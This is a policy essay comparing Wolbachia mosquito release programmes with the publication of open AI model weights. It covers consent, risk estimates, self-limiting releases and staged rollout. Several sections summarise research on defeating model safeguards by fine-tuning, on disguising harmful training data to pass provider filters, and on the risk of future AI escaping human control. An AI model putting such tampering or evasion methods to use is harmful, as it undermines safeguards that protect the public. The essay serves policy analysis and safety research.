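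Özcan and colleagues propose moving AI closer to the mosquito arrangement by making a model's degree of openness depend on rigorous assessment and "demonstrated safety". The case for this is that an authority can later reverse a mistaken refusal but cannot recall weights it wrongly allowed to be released. The developer also has the only copy of the model before publication, so it is best placed to produce the evidence.

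Nobody can prove that a release is perfectly safe, though. Requiring such proof would have blocked the Wolbachia release, which CSIRO estimated had a 12.5% chance of causing added harm, and left Cairns without a useful method of controlling dengue. Instead, the programme had to show that its mosquitoes would probably be no worse than the wild ones. A fair standard for AI developers would have to be similarly modest, because a stricter one would amount to a ban.

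Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, puts the burden on the government instead. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, thinks that developers should normally be free to publish. To block a release, a government should need clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
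2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, without merely moving the model to another country or website?

Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary fraud would not count. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed this threshold, but expected that one would.

The second question is valuable because it makes a regulator consider whether a refusal would work. The first question uses the moving comparator, so if each model makes catastrophe only slightly easier than the last, no model ever makes it "much easier". A fixed baseline would solve this without changing the rest of the test.

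A government also cannot have clear evidence about a model that nobody has tested. Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This suggests requiring the developer to test the altered model and hand over the results, and requiring the authority to give reasons for a refusal. If the tests left serious doubt about mass casualties, the authority could delay publication while somebody ran better ones. Most models are far from posing that risk, and their developers could publish them.

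### Weighing deaths against later dangers

Even convincing evidence of danger may not settle whether to release a model, because publication also has benefits. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) roughly estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models were available only with good safeguards.

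The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is an average over many years with few deaths and a few years with very many. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be deadlier than COVID-19. The estimate depends heavily on how many competent people want to start a pandemic, which nobody knows.

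Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of publishing probably outweigh these deaths. The larger danger is that much more powerful AI systems might later escape human control, which Greenblatt considers roughly 30% likely. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent this, and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

The conclusion is sensitive to very small changes in the risk of human extinction. In a world of about 8 billion people, 100,000 deaths are equivalent to a 1 in 80,000 chance that everybody dies. A year of open weights would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that, but the harm would double if it raised the chance by the same amount. No one can measure such a small effect, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. One reader objected that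 safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which would make the benefit of publishing the most capable models even smaller.

Greenblatt would therefore campaign neither for nor against releasing models at this level. The balance would probably change for a model that made AI research about one and a half times as fast, could copy itself and survive without human help, or could greatly speed up the design of new biological weapons. Greenblatt also expects any company whose models are near these levels to test them properly and explain its decision honestly.

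The CSIRO analysts expected little harm, and the people exposed to it would also be the ones protected from dengue, so the analysts never had to make such a trade. If a company released the models Greenblatt describes, some people would die so that others might be safer later, and the company has no obvious right to make that choice for them. Greenblatt would regard such a release as "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

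## Choosing a form of release that limits itself

Risk estimates can be wrong, so a regulator should also ask whether a different form of release would do less lasting harm. A mosquito programme can release only males, whose effect ends when the releases stop. An AI developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, try to make the model resist tampering, publish a smaller model, or keep the weights private and let customers adapt the model on the developer's own computers. These limits differ mainly in how easily others can remove them.

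### Releasing only males

Male mosquitoes do not bite or pass *Wolbachia* to their young, so a male-only release works only by keeping wild females' eggs from hatching. According to *Potential applications of insect symbionts in biotechnology* (2015), this method wiped out a population of disease-carrying *Culex* mosquitoes in Myanmar in 1967, before anyone knew why the matings were sterile.

The effect wears off because the released males die and leave no infected young. In Singapore they have a half-life of four days, so about 8 of every 1,000 are still alive after four weeks. Wild males then father the next generation, and mosquitoes from neighbouring streets help the population recover. So a city that wants lasting protection has to breed, sort and release males indefinitely.

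*Dengue Suppression by Male Wolbachia-Infected Mosquitoes* (Lim, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the method in 15 areas of high-rise public housing in Singapore, home to about 724,000 people. The researchers randomly chose eight areas for releases from 2022 to 2024, and the other seven had only ordinary mosquito control. The areas were at least 700 metres apart. Where no major road or water marked the edge of a release area, staff also released males in a buffer zone up to 300 metres wide.

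Staff released males twice a week, for a total of one to six per resident per week. For the 393,000 residents of the release areas, that is about 400,000 to 2.4 million mosquitoes a week. Even at the lowest rate, each square kilometre received as many mosquitoes in just over two weeks as Edge Hill in Cairns did in its entire replacement release.

The number of female *Aedes aegypti* per trap fell from 0.18 to 0.041 in the release areas and rose from 0.19 to 0.277 in the other areas. Among residents who had lived with the releases for at least six months, 354 of 5,722 dengue tests were positive (6%), compared with 1,519 of 7,080 in the other areas (21%). After adjustment for differences between the areas, efficacy was 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%). That is close to the 77% in Yogyakarta, but the two cities are too different to rank the methods fairly.

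Chang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence*, counted all reported dengue cases in the same trial. Before it began, the release areas and the other areas both had about 18 cases per 100,000 residents a month. During the trial, the release areas had 11 and the others 37. The researchers estimate that the releases prevented about 2,350 cases, while 1,037 still occurred. Their main analysis found no clear benefit in the first five months. After that, the estimated reduction ranged from 28% to 84% across three-month periods, with wide margins of error.

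Lim and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that male-only releases would be cost-effective in Singapore even at 40% efficacy. A poorer city might find it harder to pay for mosquitoes every week, and would lose its protection if the money ran out. Medellín could close its factory because *Wolbachia* was already established there. A city that chooses male-only releases gives up that advantage so that it can end the intervention by stopping the releases.

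An ordinary permit is also more useful when a release can be stopped. In 2017, the US Environmental Protection Agency registered MosquitoMate's males for five years. If such a registration lapses and the company stops selling, the released males soon disappear, whereas an established infection would stay.

### When females get through

Factories separate the sexes by machine, but the machines can miss a few females. A few infected females would normally pose little risk, because the infected share of the population would be far below the invasion threshold. In a male-only programme, however, the released males remove this protection.

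Suppose there are ten released males for every wild one, and they compete equally well for mates. An uninfected female then has a 1 in 11 chance of a fertile mating, so on average she has 9% of the normal number of young. An infected female can breed with any of the males. If she loses 20% of her eggs to the infection, as happens with *w*Mel, she has 80% of the normal number, nearly nine times as many as an uninfected female. Her daughters inherit the infection and the same advantage.

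*Strategies for Introducing Wolbachia to Reduce Transmission of Mosquito-Borne Diseases* (2011) proposes using this effect on purpose. In its model, a programme can establish *Wolbachia* by releasing almost only males, which exposes residents to fewer biting females. If *Wolbachia* becomes established by accident, the released males can breed with the local females and no longer suppress the population. The new population may still spread less dengue than the old one, but the city has a permanent release that nobody approved.

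Soh, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies to Mitigate Establishment under the Wolbachia Incompatible Insect Technique*, simulated releasing 10,000 males a week for 100 weeks, with some females missed in sorting. The infection became established when one released mosquito in 1,000 was female, and also when only one in a billion was. The second result is hard to believe. At that error rate, the million mosquitoes released would include only a thousandth of a female, so fractions of a mosquito can apparently breed in the model.

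At the scale of Singapore's trial, a sorting error rate of one in 1,000 would mean releasing at least 400 females a week, while one in a billion would mean releasing a single female every 8 to 49 years. *Modelling the Wolbachia incompatible insect technique* (2020) recommends models that include chance, which matters a lot when so few females are released. It finds that a programme is most likely to eliminate the mosquitoes without establishing *Wolbachia* if it sorts very accurately and releases only moderate numbers of males. Releasing more males would give any female released by mistake a larger advantage.

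Singapore adds a second safeguard by irradiating the mosquitoes after sorting. The dose is high enough to sterilise any remaining females but low enough for the males to compete for mates. Irradiation has to start before an infection becomes established, because in simulations by Soh and colleagues, sterilising only the stray females did not clear an established infection. Sterilising the males as well cleared it, as did releasing males with a second, incompatible strain. *Releasing incompatible males drives strong suppression* (2021), a field trial in Australia, supports using a second strain, because the released males suppressed mosquitoes carrying *w*Mel as well as wild ones.

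A review for the European Food Safety Authority, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020), describes male-only release as self-limiting but warns that females released by mistake can undermine this. A regulator should therefore make accuracy in sorting males from females a condition of approval, have someone test it on factory samples, and require sterilisation unless the error rate is extremely low.

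### Choosing a strain that struggles to survive

A programme can also make a release easier to reverse by choosing a strain that harms its host, such as the "popcorn" strain, *w*MelPop, which has a high invasion threshold. In the early 2010s researchers released mosquitoes carrying it in two communities in northern Queensland and on an island off Vietnam. The share of mosquitoes infected rose to high levels during the releases but fell after they stopped.

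A high threshold does not guarantee this outcome. If the threshold is 60% and 90% of an isolated population is infected, the infection should keep spreading. In the trials, uninfected mosquitoes probably kept arriving from outside, and *w*MelPop also makes eggs die sooner in dry conditions. A regulator could not count on both new arrivals and dry conditions everywhere. A strain that harms its mosquito hosts also requires releasing biting females, and it provides little lasting protection.

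It might be more useful as a backup in a male-only programme. Females released by accident could still spread the infection while releases continued, but the infection would need to reach a much larger share of the population to persist after releases stopped.

### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on a very large collection of text. Training it afterwards to refuse dangerous requests leaves that knowledge in place. Developers can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts.

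O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They made a list of terms associated with biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

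The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, not on real weapons work. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, which did not show the possible answers side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as it took to defeat the safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

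O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much material an attacker would need.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A person who already has the right document gains less from the model, though it may still help a beginner by explaining the document.

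### Whether missing knowledge stays missing

Later experiments suggest that filtering works better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th. These figures measure how little the model learned about medicine in pretraining, not how much work it would take to restore that knowledge.

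Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured more directly how much fine-tuning it takes to restore knowledge, again using medicine. During pretraining on filtered text, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make its predictions of medical text worse. To match an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. This is a large improvement for a simple method, but it still has to work in models hundreds of times larger.

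Results from models of biological data are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtered models regained almost all of the missing ability when researchers fine-tuned them on the excluded data. Larger models required more computing to do so. Filtering can therefore increase the computing needed to add a capability, but it cannot prevent someone from adding it.

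The value of filtering also depends on how easily people can find the missing data. The developers of one open genome model left certain viruses out of its training data, and the model became better at predicting them after researchers supplied the missing sequences. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for restricting access to a small part of new pathogen data. This would keep filtering effective for longer, but it wouldn't help with data that is already public.

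Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole areas of science but does little to prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which take no specialised knowledge. They also note that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. In computer security, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so it may be impossible to remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

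### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. Some methods simulate an attack during training and teach the model to keep refusing harmful requests afterwards. Others disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful answers.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. Tampering could raise every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were just as vulnerable in a shorter trial.

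One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also damaged the model, which scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 without the defence. Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. In one model, a carefully tuned defence reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help against careless users, but people who have the weights can choose a stronger attack.

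Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and results. Inventors often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers have generally needed no more than several hundred to break them. A regulator should give a developer credit for tamper resistance only if outsiders have tried to defeat it, and on present evidence that credit would be small.

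### Publishing a smaller or narrower model

A developer can keep its strongest model on its own computers and publish a weaker one. Google hosts Gemini and publishes the smaller Gemma models. The limit is fairly durable because a small model lacks general ability, which is expensive to add. For example, even after OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss in hacking, its poor planning held it back.

Small models do improve, though. Developers can train them on the answers of larger ones, and better software can help a model plan or use tools. A limit on size would soon be out of date, so a regulator would have to judge a small model by what it can do.

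Narrowing a model makes it safer only if its speciality is harmless. A model trained only to translate letters would do little to help someone attack a power station. A protein model is also narrow, but its speciality worries people who study biological weapons.

### Letting customers fine-tune without a download

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends training examples to the provider, which adapts a copy of the model and runs it for the customer. The customer can get a model suited to its work without having the weights. The provider can inspect the examples, test the adapted model and switch it off.

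Those checks can fail. Hossain and colleagues describe research in which people disguised harmful training data so that it passed a provider's filters, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection as an unsolved problem. But a provider that discovers the abuse later can still delete the altered model and close the account.

With hosted fine-tuning, customers and researchers lose the independence that downloaded weights would give them, and some customers could not use the service at all. A hospital, for example, may not be allowed to send patient records to the provider. A regulator should therefore have evidence of serious danger before requiring hosted fine-tuning for a model that a developer wants to publish.

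### Limits that somebody wants to remove

Male mosquitoes do not pass on *Wolbachia*, so the limit on a male-only release like Singapore's is biological and does not depend on residents' cooperation. Nobody there can remove that limit, and hardly anyone would want to. The limits on a published model, however, have to withstand people who have a copy, unlimited time and sometimes a strong reason to remove them.

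Among open-weight models, the nearest equivalent to a self-limiting release is a model trained without dangerous knowledge, because an attacker has to supply what the weights lack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for managing these risks. The other is an audit with full access to the model, so that testers can alter it as an attacker might.

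A filter can miss dangerous documents, much as a mosquito factory's sorting can miss females. Rathi and Radford found that an inaccurate filter can still work if the developer sets it to remove more text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A regulator could require developers to measure how much their filters miss, just as it would require a factory to measure its sorting errors. Developers have an advantage over the factory because they can test the finished model for knowledge the filter was meant to keep out before anyone else has a copy.

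But the weights of a filtered model remain available after its developer stops supplying them, and the missing knowledge becomes easier to restore as computing gets cheaper and more information becomes public. Hosted fine-tuning is closer to a male-only release in this respect, because the provider can end it by stopping the service.

The right form of release therefore depends on the danger. If a model's main risk is specialised biological knowledge, its developer may be able to release the model without that knowledge, provided that testers cannot easily restore it. If the risk is hacking, filtering would probably also remove much of what defenders need. A regulator that considers the hacking risk too high would do better to ask for a weaker model or hosted access.

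## Getting agreement from the people affected

In an ordinary medical study, researchers ask each person for consent and leave out anyone who refuses. They cannot leave people out of a Wolbachia release, because the mosquitoes can fly into the gardens of people who did not agree. The programmes in Australia and Indonesia therefore sought the agreement of whole communities, and had to decide what would count as agreement. When a developer wants to publish a model's weights, it is hard even to know whom to ask.

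### Two years of questions in Cairns

The programme began studying the people of Cairns in 2008, more than two years before it released any mosquitoes there. *The Importance of Long-Term Social Research in Enabling Participation* (McNaughton, 2012) describes interviews, focus groups and telephone surveys that concentrated on Gordonvale and Yorkeys Knob, the first two release sites. The aim was to learn what residents already believed about dengue and what they would want to know before deciding.

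Many residents thought dengue mosquitoes bred in swamps and creeks as well as in gardens, so they expected a release to fill the whole area with biting insects. They also remembered the cane toad, which people had released near Gordonvale in the 1930s to control pests and which became a notorious pest itself. When surveyors asked for an example of biological pest control, 62% of residents named the toad.

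Residents worried most that the bacterium might pass to people or other animals. The scientists were confident that it would not, but they ran new experiments because residents wanted direct evidence. *What Makes Community Engagement Effective?* (Kolopack, Parsons and Lavery, 2015) reports that the experiments found no transfer to people and that the programme later also showed the results to regulators.

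Residents also asked for an independent review and official approval. The programme arranged the CSIRO risk analysis partly in response, and Murray and colleagues included residents in the workshops that estimated the risks. By June 2010, 84% of people who filled in a questionnaire after a public presentation supported a release, provided that a regulator oversaw it, the programme kept them informed and CSIRO found it safe. Support with conditions is more useful than plain approval because anyone can check whether the programme met them. People who attend a presentation may not be typical, but in a March 2010 telephone survey of randomly chosen numbers, 85% found the method acceptable, while 66% found insecticide acceptable.

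Staff then asked hundreds of households for permission. If a household refused, staff released no mosquitoes there or on adjoining properties, and offered to set a trap. The programme had promised not to "foist" the mosquitoes on an unwilling community, but it apparently never set a required level of support. One of its engagement officers told Kolopack and colleagues that staff judged support by how many people signed up and whether strong opposition appeared.

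A household that refused could keep release staff away, but the mosquitoes could still reach it. Some who refused complained that the programme was "just going to release them anyway". Kolopack and colleagues accept that such a release inevitably imposes the technology on some people who said no, and leave open what a programme owes those people.

### From signatures to surveys in Townsville

Asking every household would have taken too long in Townsville, a city of about 187,000 people where releases began in October 2014. *Scaled deployment of Wolbachia to protect the community from dengue* (O'Neill, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme instead publicised its plans, hired a market research company to survey residents, and answered most complaints within a day. Residents could opt out of direct participation, such as hosting a container of mosquito eggs, but this made little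 difference to their exposure because the programme needed containers at only about one home in five.

The programme also set up a reference group with members from the city council, the health service, the local Indigenous community, businesses and schools. Before releases began, the group had to advise whether the programme had done enough to inform and listen to people. This was a narrower question than whether the city wanted the mosquitoes, since a member could be satisfied with the consultation and still think the release was a bad idea.

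Later in the project, more than 6,000 households and several hundred schoolchildren raised the mosquitoes themselves. This is probably better evidence of support than any survey, since looking after a box of larvae takes some effort.

### Consent and refusal around Yogyakarta

In Indonesia, the ethics committee at first required individual consent. About 95% of adults signed in the first two communities, both in Sleman district outside Yogyakarta. Each refusal ruled out releases in an area 25 to 50 metres across, so the 5% who refused kept releases out of more than 5% of the land, as project leader Adi Utarini explains in The Conversation's *How we convinced people to trust a new innovative approach*. Utarini also found that asking people one by one could cause conflict, because these communities usually decide such matters together.

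People who have signed consent forms may still object. In the community of Nogotirto, about 159 people objected before the release, and around half of them had already signed, according to Tantowijoyo, Andari and colleagues (2020), in *Stable establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti populations in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*. One resident had organised the opposition, asking whether the mosquitoes were safe and who would compensate people if they were not. The programme agreed not to release mosquitoes in part of Nogotirto, but *Wolbachia* slowly spread there anyway.

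For the next two communities, in Bantul district, the programme asked the elected leaders of neighbourhood units of about 40 to 50 households. All 16 leaders agreed. Individuals could still refuse, but none did. Tantowijoyo and colleagues report fewer worries there than in Sleman and think the collective method suited people better. However, the form of consent may not explain the difference, because the programme had also switched from releasing adult mosquitoes to putting out eggs, which made biting less noticeable. People may also find it harder to object once their neighbourhood's leader has agreed.

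*Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* reports that the provincial and city governments approved the later releases in the city itself, and that staff asked heads of households for consent to take part in surveys and to host a container or a trap. The programme still surveyed households about whether they accepted the mosquitoes, but it no longer asked each resident to consent to the release.

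### The release that Bali postponed

Indonesia next planned releases in Denpasar, the capital of Bali, and Buleleng, in the north of the island. The plan involved some 200 million eggs, according to *Govt insists on releasing Wolbachia mosquitoes in dengue fight despite Bali protests* (Loasana, 2023). Residents feared that the bacterium would infect people and that a surge of mosquitoes would spread other diseases and drive away tourists. The Hindu organisation Puskor Hindunesia was among those calling for a delay, according to Bali Discovery. The releases were due to begin on 13 November 2023, but the authorities postponed them. Four days later, a health ministry spokesperson said that officials would explain the method "until the public is ready", according to VOI's *Still Pro Against, Aedes Aegypti Wolbachia DHF's Release Is Postponed In Bali*.

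*Worry not of Wolbachia*, a 2024 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, describes the plan as cancelled and blames disinformation. False rumours did do harm in Indonesia. In one part of Bandung, up to 30% of about 350 hosting points dropped out after a hoax, according to Antara's *Kemenkes sebut hoaks jadi tantangan program nyamuk ber-Wolbachia di Bandung*. But people in Cairns had much the same worries in 2008, before anyone was campaigning against the method, and the programme treated those worries as reasonable questions.

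The plan also had plenty of support. More than 10,000 households had volunteered to host containers, according to the World Mosquito Program's page *Bali*. But the number of volunteers is a poor guide to how many other people object or how strongly, and in Bali the objectors were numerous or influential enough to stop the release.

Dengue cases in Bali then more than doubled, from about 7,000 in 2023 to 15,179 in 2024, when 25 people died, according to Antara's *Dinkes Bali angkat kembali inovasi Wolbachia di tengah lonjakan DBD*. The postponement can explain only a small part of this increase, because *Wolbachia* takes six months or more to spread through a city's mosquitoes and cases peaked in May. Gianyar, the district with the most cases, was also not in the plan. The harm from the refusal would grow each year, though, since Denpasar alone had nine of the deaths.

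The head of Bali's health office still favoured the method but did not dare to go ahead. He wanted the national government to designate Bali for releases, so that no one would have grounds to refuse. That might well reduce dengue, but the residents would no longer be asked. Releases continued elsewhere in Indonesia. *Govt mulls over expanding Wolbachia-based dengue control* (Uli, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the government was considering dozens more cities, with limited funding as one of the main obstacles.

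### Who measures acceptance

Critics can fairly object that the organisation that wanted to release the mosquitoes also judged whether people accepted them. It commissioned the surveys, chose the questions and decided whether the answers were good enough.

In Fiji, Kiribati and Vanuatu, surveyors explained the method and then asked whether people approved of releasing mosquitoes "with good bacteria to reduce dengue". Between 96% and 98% did, though no more than a third had ever heard of the programme, according to *Successful introgression of wMel Wolbachia into Aedes aegypti populations*. Describing the bacteria as "good" made it harder to say no. Because approval was already so high before the programme had done any work in the community, the survey could not show whether that work made any difference.

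In Townsville, the first published survey results on comfort with community releases date from December 2014, two months after releases began. Earlier surveys covered only comfort with "the research". Kolopack and colleagues studied the Cairns programme from outside, but they had to rely on its staff to find interviewees, and they acknowledge that opponents were harder to find than supporters.

The programme can reasonably reply that an outside company ran the Townsville surveys, staff kept records of complaints, and thousands of households gave practical help. Opponents also stopped the release in Bali, which they could hardly have done if the consultation had been only for show. And leaving things as they are imposes dengue on people in these cities, who never consented to it.

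So most residents probably did not mind the releases. Kolopack and colleagues think the majority around Cairns were "tolerators", who were content for the trials to proceed but did not want to get involved. Some supporters misunderstood the plan and wished the staff luck in killing the mosquitoes. *Awareness and perception of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti as a dengue control method* (Rosyad, Geater and colleagues, 2022) found that few residents of Yogyakarta knew about the programme two years after it started there. Toleration may be enough for a method with good evidence of safety. But a regulator could easily measure support more fairly by having someone else write the questions and setting the required level of support before anyone sees the answers.

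### Whose agreement published weights would need

Gordonvale had 4,420 residents when the programme began its research, so staff could go door to door. Nobody can draw a similar boundary around the people affected by an AI model. If a criminal uses a published speech model to imitate someone's son on the telephone, the parent who answers could live in any country and may never have used AI. The same is true of a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted cyberattack.

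A developer who publishes a speech model also cannot exempt objectors from its effects. In Sleman, exclusion zones gave objectors some extra time, and a trap in the house might catch a few mosquitoes, but people who object to a speech model have no equivalent. Nobody can consent for everyone affected, as neighbourhood leaders did in Bantul, because the model can affect anyone with a telephone and no office represents all those people.

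People rarely give this kind of consent to a new technology. Nobody voted on whether to allow cars, and societies dealt with their harms later through speed limits, insurance and safer designs. Dealing with harms later is a good approach for most AI models, but a poor one for a model that could contribute to mass casualties, because later laws cannot withdraw the released weights. For such models, a regulator has to look for a substitute for consent.

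**Public consultation** is the easiest to arrange. In early 2024, the NTIA invited written comments on open weights, allowed about a month, and received more than 300, with a wide range of arguments from companies, researchers, campaigners and private individuals. But only people who already follow AI policy are likely to notice such an invitation. In Cairns, researchers telephoned random numbers and reached people who would never have written to a government agency. The NTIA also asked about policy in general, so nobody who replied was agreeing to the release of a particular model.

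Legislatures have a better claim to speak for others, because voters choose and can remove them. They resemble the neighbourhood leaders in Bantul, but each of those leaders answered to about 50 households on a matter they could all discuss, while a legislator answers to many thousands of people on every subject. Legislators also answer only to their own voters. The California governor's veto of SB 1047 affected people in Brazil and Indonesia who had no vote in California. Still, a legislature can set a limit on acceptable risk and give an agency the power to apply it, which is probably the most legitimate arrangement available.

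Outside reviewers, such as the four organisations that tested Inkling, can discover whether a model is dangerous. But they have no right to accept the danger on other people's behalf, and the developer usually picks them. The members of Townsville's reference group were going to live with the result of the mosquito release, though they were not experts on mosquitoes. A regulator could give the reviewers' findings to a panel of ordinary people chosen by lot, much like the citizens' assembly that Greenblatt suggests. The panel could not consent for the whole world either, but the developer would at least have to justify the release to people it had not selected.

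### Whether consent would favour a few companies

Many supporters of open weights would see a consent requirement as favoring the largest AI companies. Publishing a model lets universities, small firms and poorer countries use and change it without anyone's permission. If a developer needed public agreement to publish weights but not to sell hosted access, companies that keep their weights private would have an advantage. They would also find it easier to pay for the process. In the single city of Townsville, community engagement took 23% of the Wolbachia budget.

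A consent process can also give too much weight to people who say no. Utarini complained that the rules in Sleman protected residents who refused the mosquitoes more than those who wanted them. A regulator that blocks an open model can similarly overlook the people who would have benefited from it, because many of them do not yet know what they would have used it for.

This is a strong argument against requiring consent for open models in general, but it is much weaker for the few that could help somebody cause a catastrophe. The largest models need expensive hardware, so publishing their weights gives less power to a village school than to a company with its own data centre. Publication also lets more people use a model without giving them a say in whether it is published. A handful of companies make that decision, and everyone else has to accept it.

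A regulator could also avoid the unfairness between open and hosted models. It could require any developer of a sufficiently dangerous model to justify what it does with the model, including using it inside the company, and set a higher standard for publishing the weights because nobody can reverse publication.

### When any one party can act alone

Even if every developer publishes only what it believes is safe, a dangerous release may still happen, because one developer's mistake is enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. When several parties can each take an action that affects everybody, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens, and that party is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

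For example, suppose a release would be harmful, and each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them releases is about 65%.

| Developers able to release | At least one wrongly judges it safe | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
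| 20 | 88% | 61% |

If the ten developers made mistakes independently, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time to bring the group's risk back down to 10%. But their mistakes overlap, because they read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten relied entirely on one flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would again be 10%. The true figure is presumably between 10% and the risk if their mistakes were independent.

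Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that anyone in this position should be less willing to act than their own judgment suggests. The parties could share their evidence, take a vote, or defer to an institution that decides for all of them. Even a modest rule would help, as the last column of the table shows. If a developer could release a model only when a second developer independently agreed that it was safe, the risk with ten developers would fall from 65% to 26%. If a majority had to agree, the risk would be about 1 in 7,000.

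Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem. If a release would be beneficial, and each of ten parties has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A veto for each of the thousands of residents would have stopped every mosquito release in this history. The programmes were right to let a household refuse a container but not block the whole project.

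### The virus that farmers spread themselves

Rabbits are a serious farm pest in Australia and New Zealand, and both countries have experienced a release that went ahead without agreement. In 1995, CSIRO was testing rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to help the government decide whether to use it. In October the virus reached the mainland, probably carried by flies, and killed millions of rabbits. Australia approved deliberate releases the following year, but by then the virus had spread widely.

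In New Zealand, farmers and local authorities applied to import a virus that kills rabbits. The public commented, and in July 1997 officials refused. By late August the virus was killing rabbits on the South Island. Someone had smuggled it in, and farmers made more by putting the organs of dead rabbits through kitchen blenders, then spread the mixture on bait. The government soon stopped trying to contain the virus and legalized spreading it. The farmers' haste may have made the virus less effective at controlling rabbits, because those exposed to a weak dose, or when very young, can survive and become immune.

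New Zealand had acted as a regulator should by hearing from the public before deciding against releasing the virus, but a few people who expected to gain from it released it anyway. An unauthorized release of *Wolbachia* is much less likely to succeed. A farmer could not push the infection past the invasion threshold with a jar of infected mosquitoes, and would need a factory to breed enough of them.

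Weights are like the virus in that one person with a copy can supply everyone else. An employee who disagrees with a refusal could leak the file, as could an outside tester. A regulator that asks the public whether to allow a release therefore has to check that the developer can keep the weights secure until the public answers, and afterwards if the answer is no.

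## Releasing in stages

If the public says yes, the release can still happen in stages. A mosquito programme can start in one small town and use the results to decide whether to release in a city. AI developers have released some models in stages since 2019, but with a model it is harder to find an early stage that is both informative and reversible.

### From cages to cities

The *Wolbachia* programme widened its releases over about fifteen years, and each step had a question to answer.

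| Step | Place and start | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Before 2011 | *w*Mel blocks dengue virus and passes reliably from mother to young |
| Field cages | Cairns, before 2011 | It can take over a caged population |
| Two small towns | Gordonvale and Yorkeys Knob, 2011 | It can take over a wild population and stay there |
| Parts of a city | Cairns, 2013 | It can hold its ground and spread among uninfected neighbours |
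| A whole city | Townsville, 2014 | Staff and residents can cover a large area quickly and cheaply |
| Randomised trials | Yogyakarta, 2017; Belo Horizonte, 2021 | Fewer people catch dengue |
| National programmes | Brazil and elsewhere | Health services can run the method routinely |

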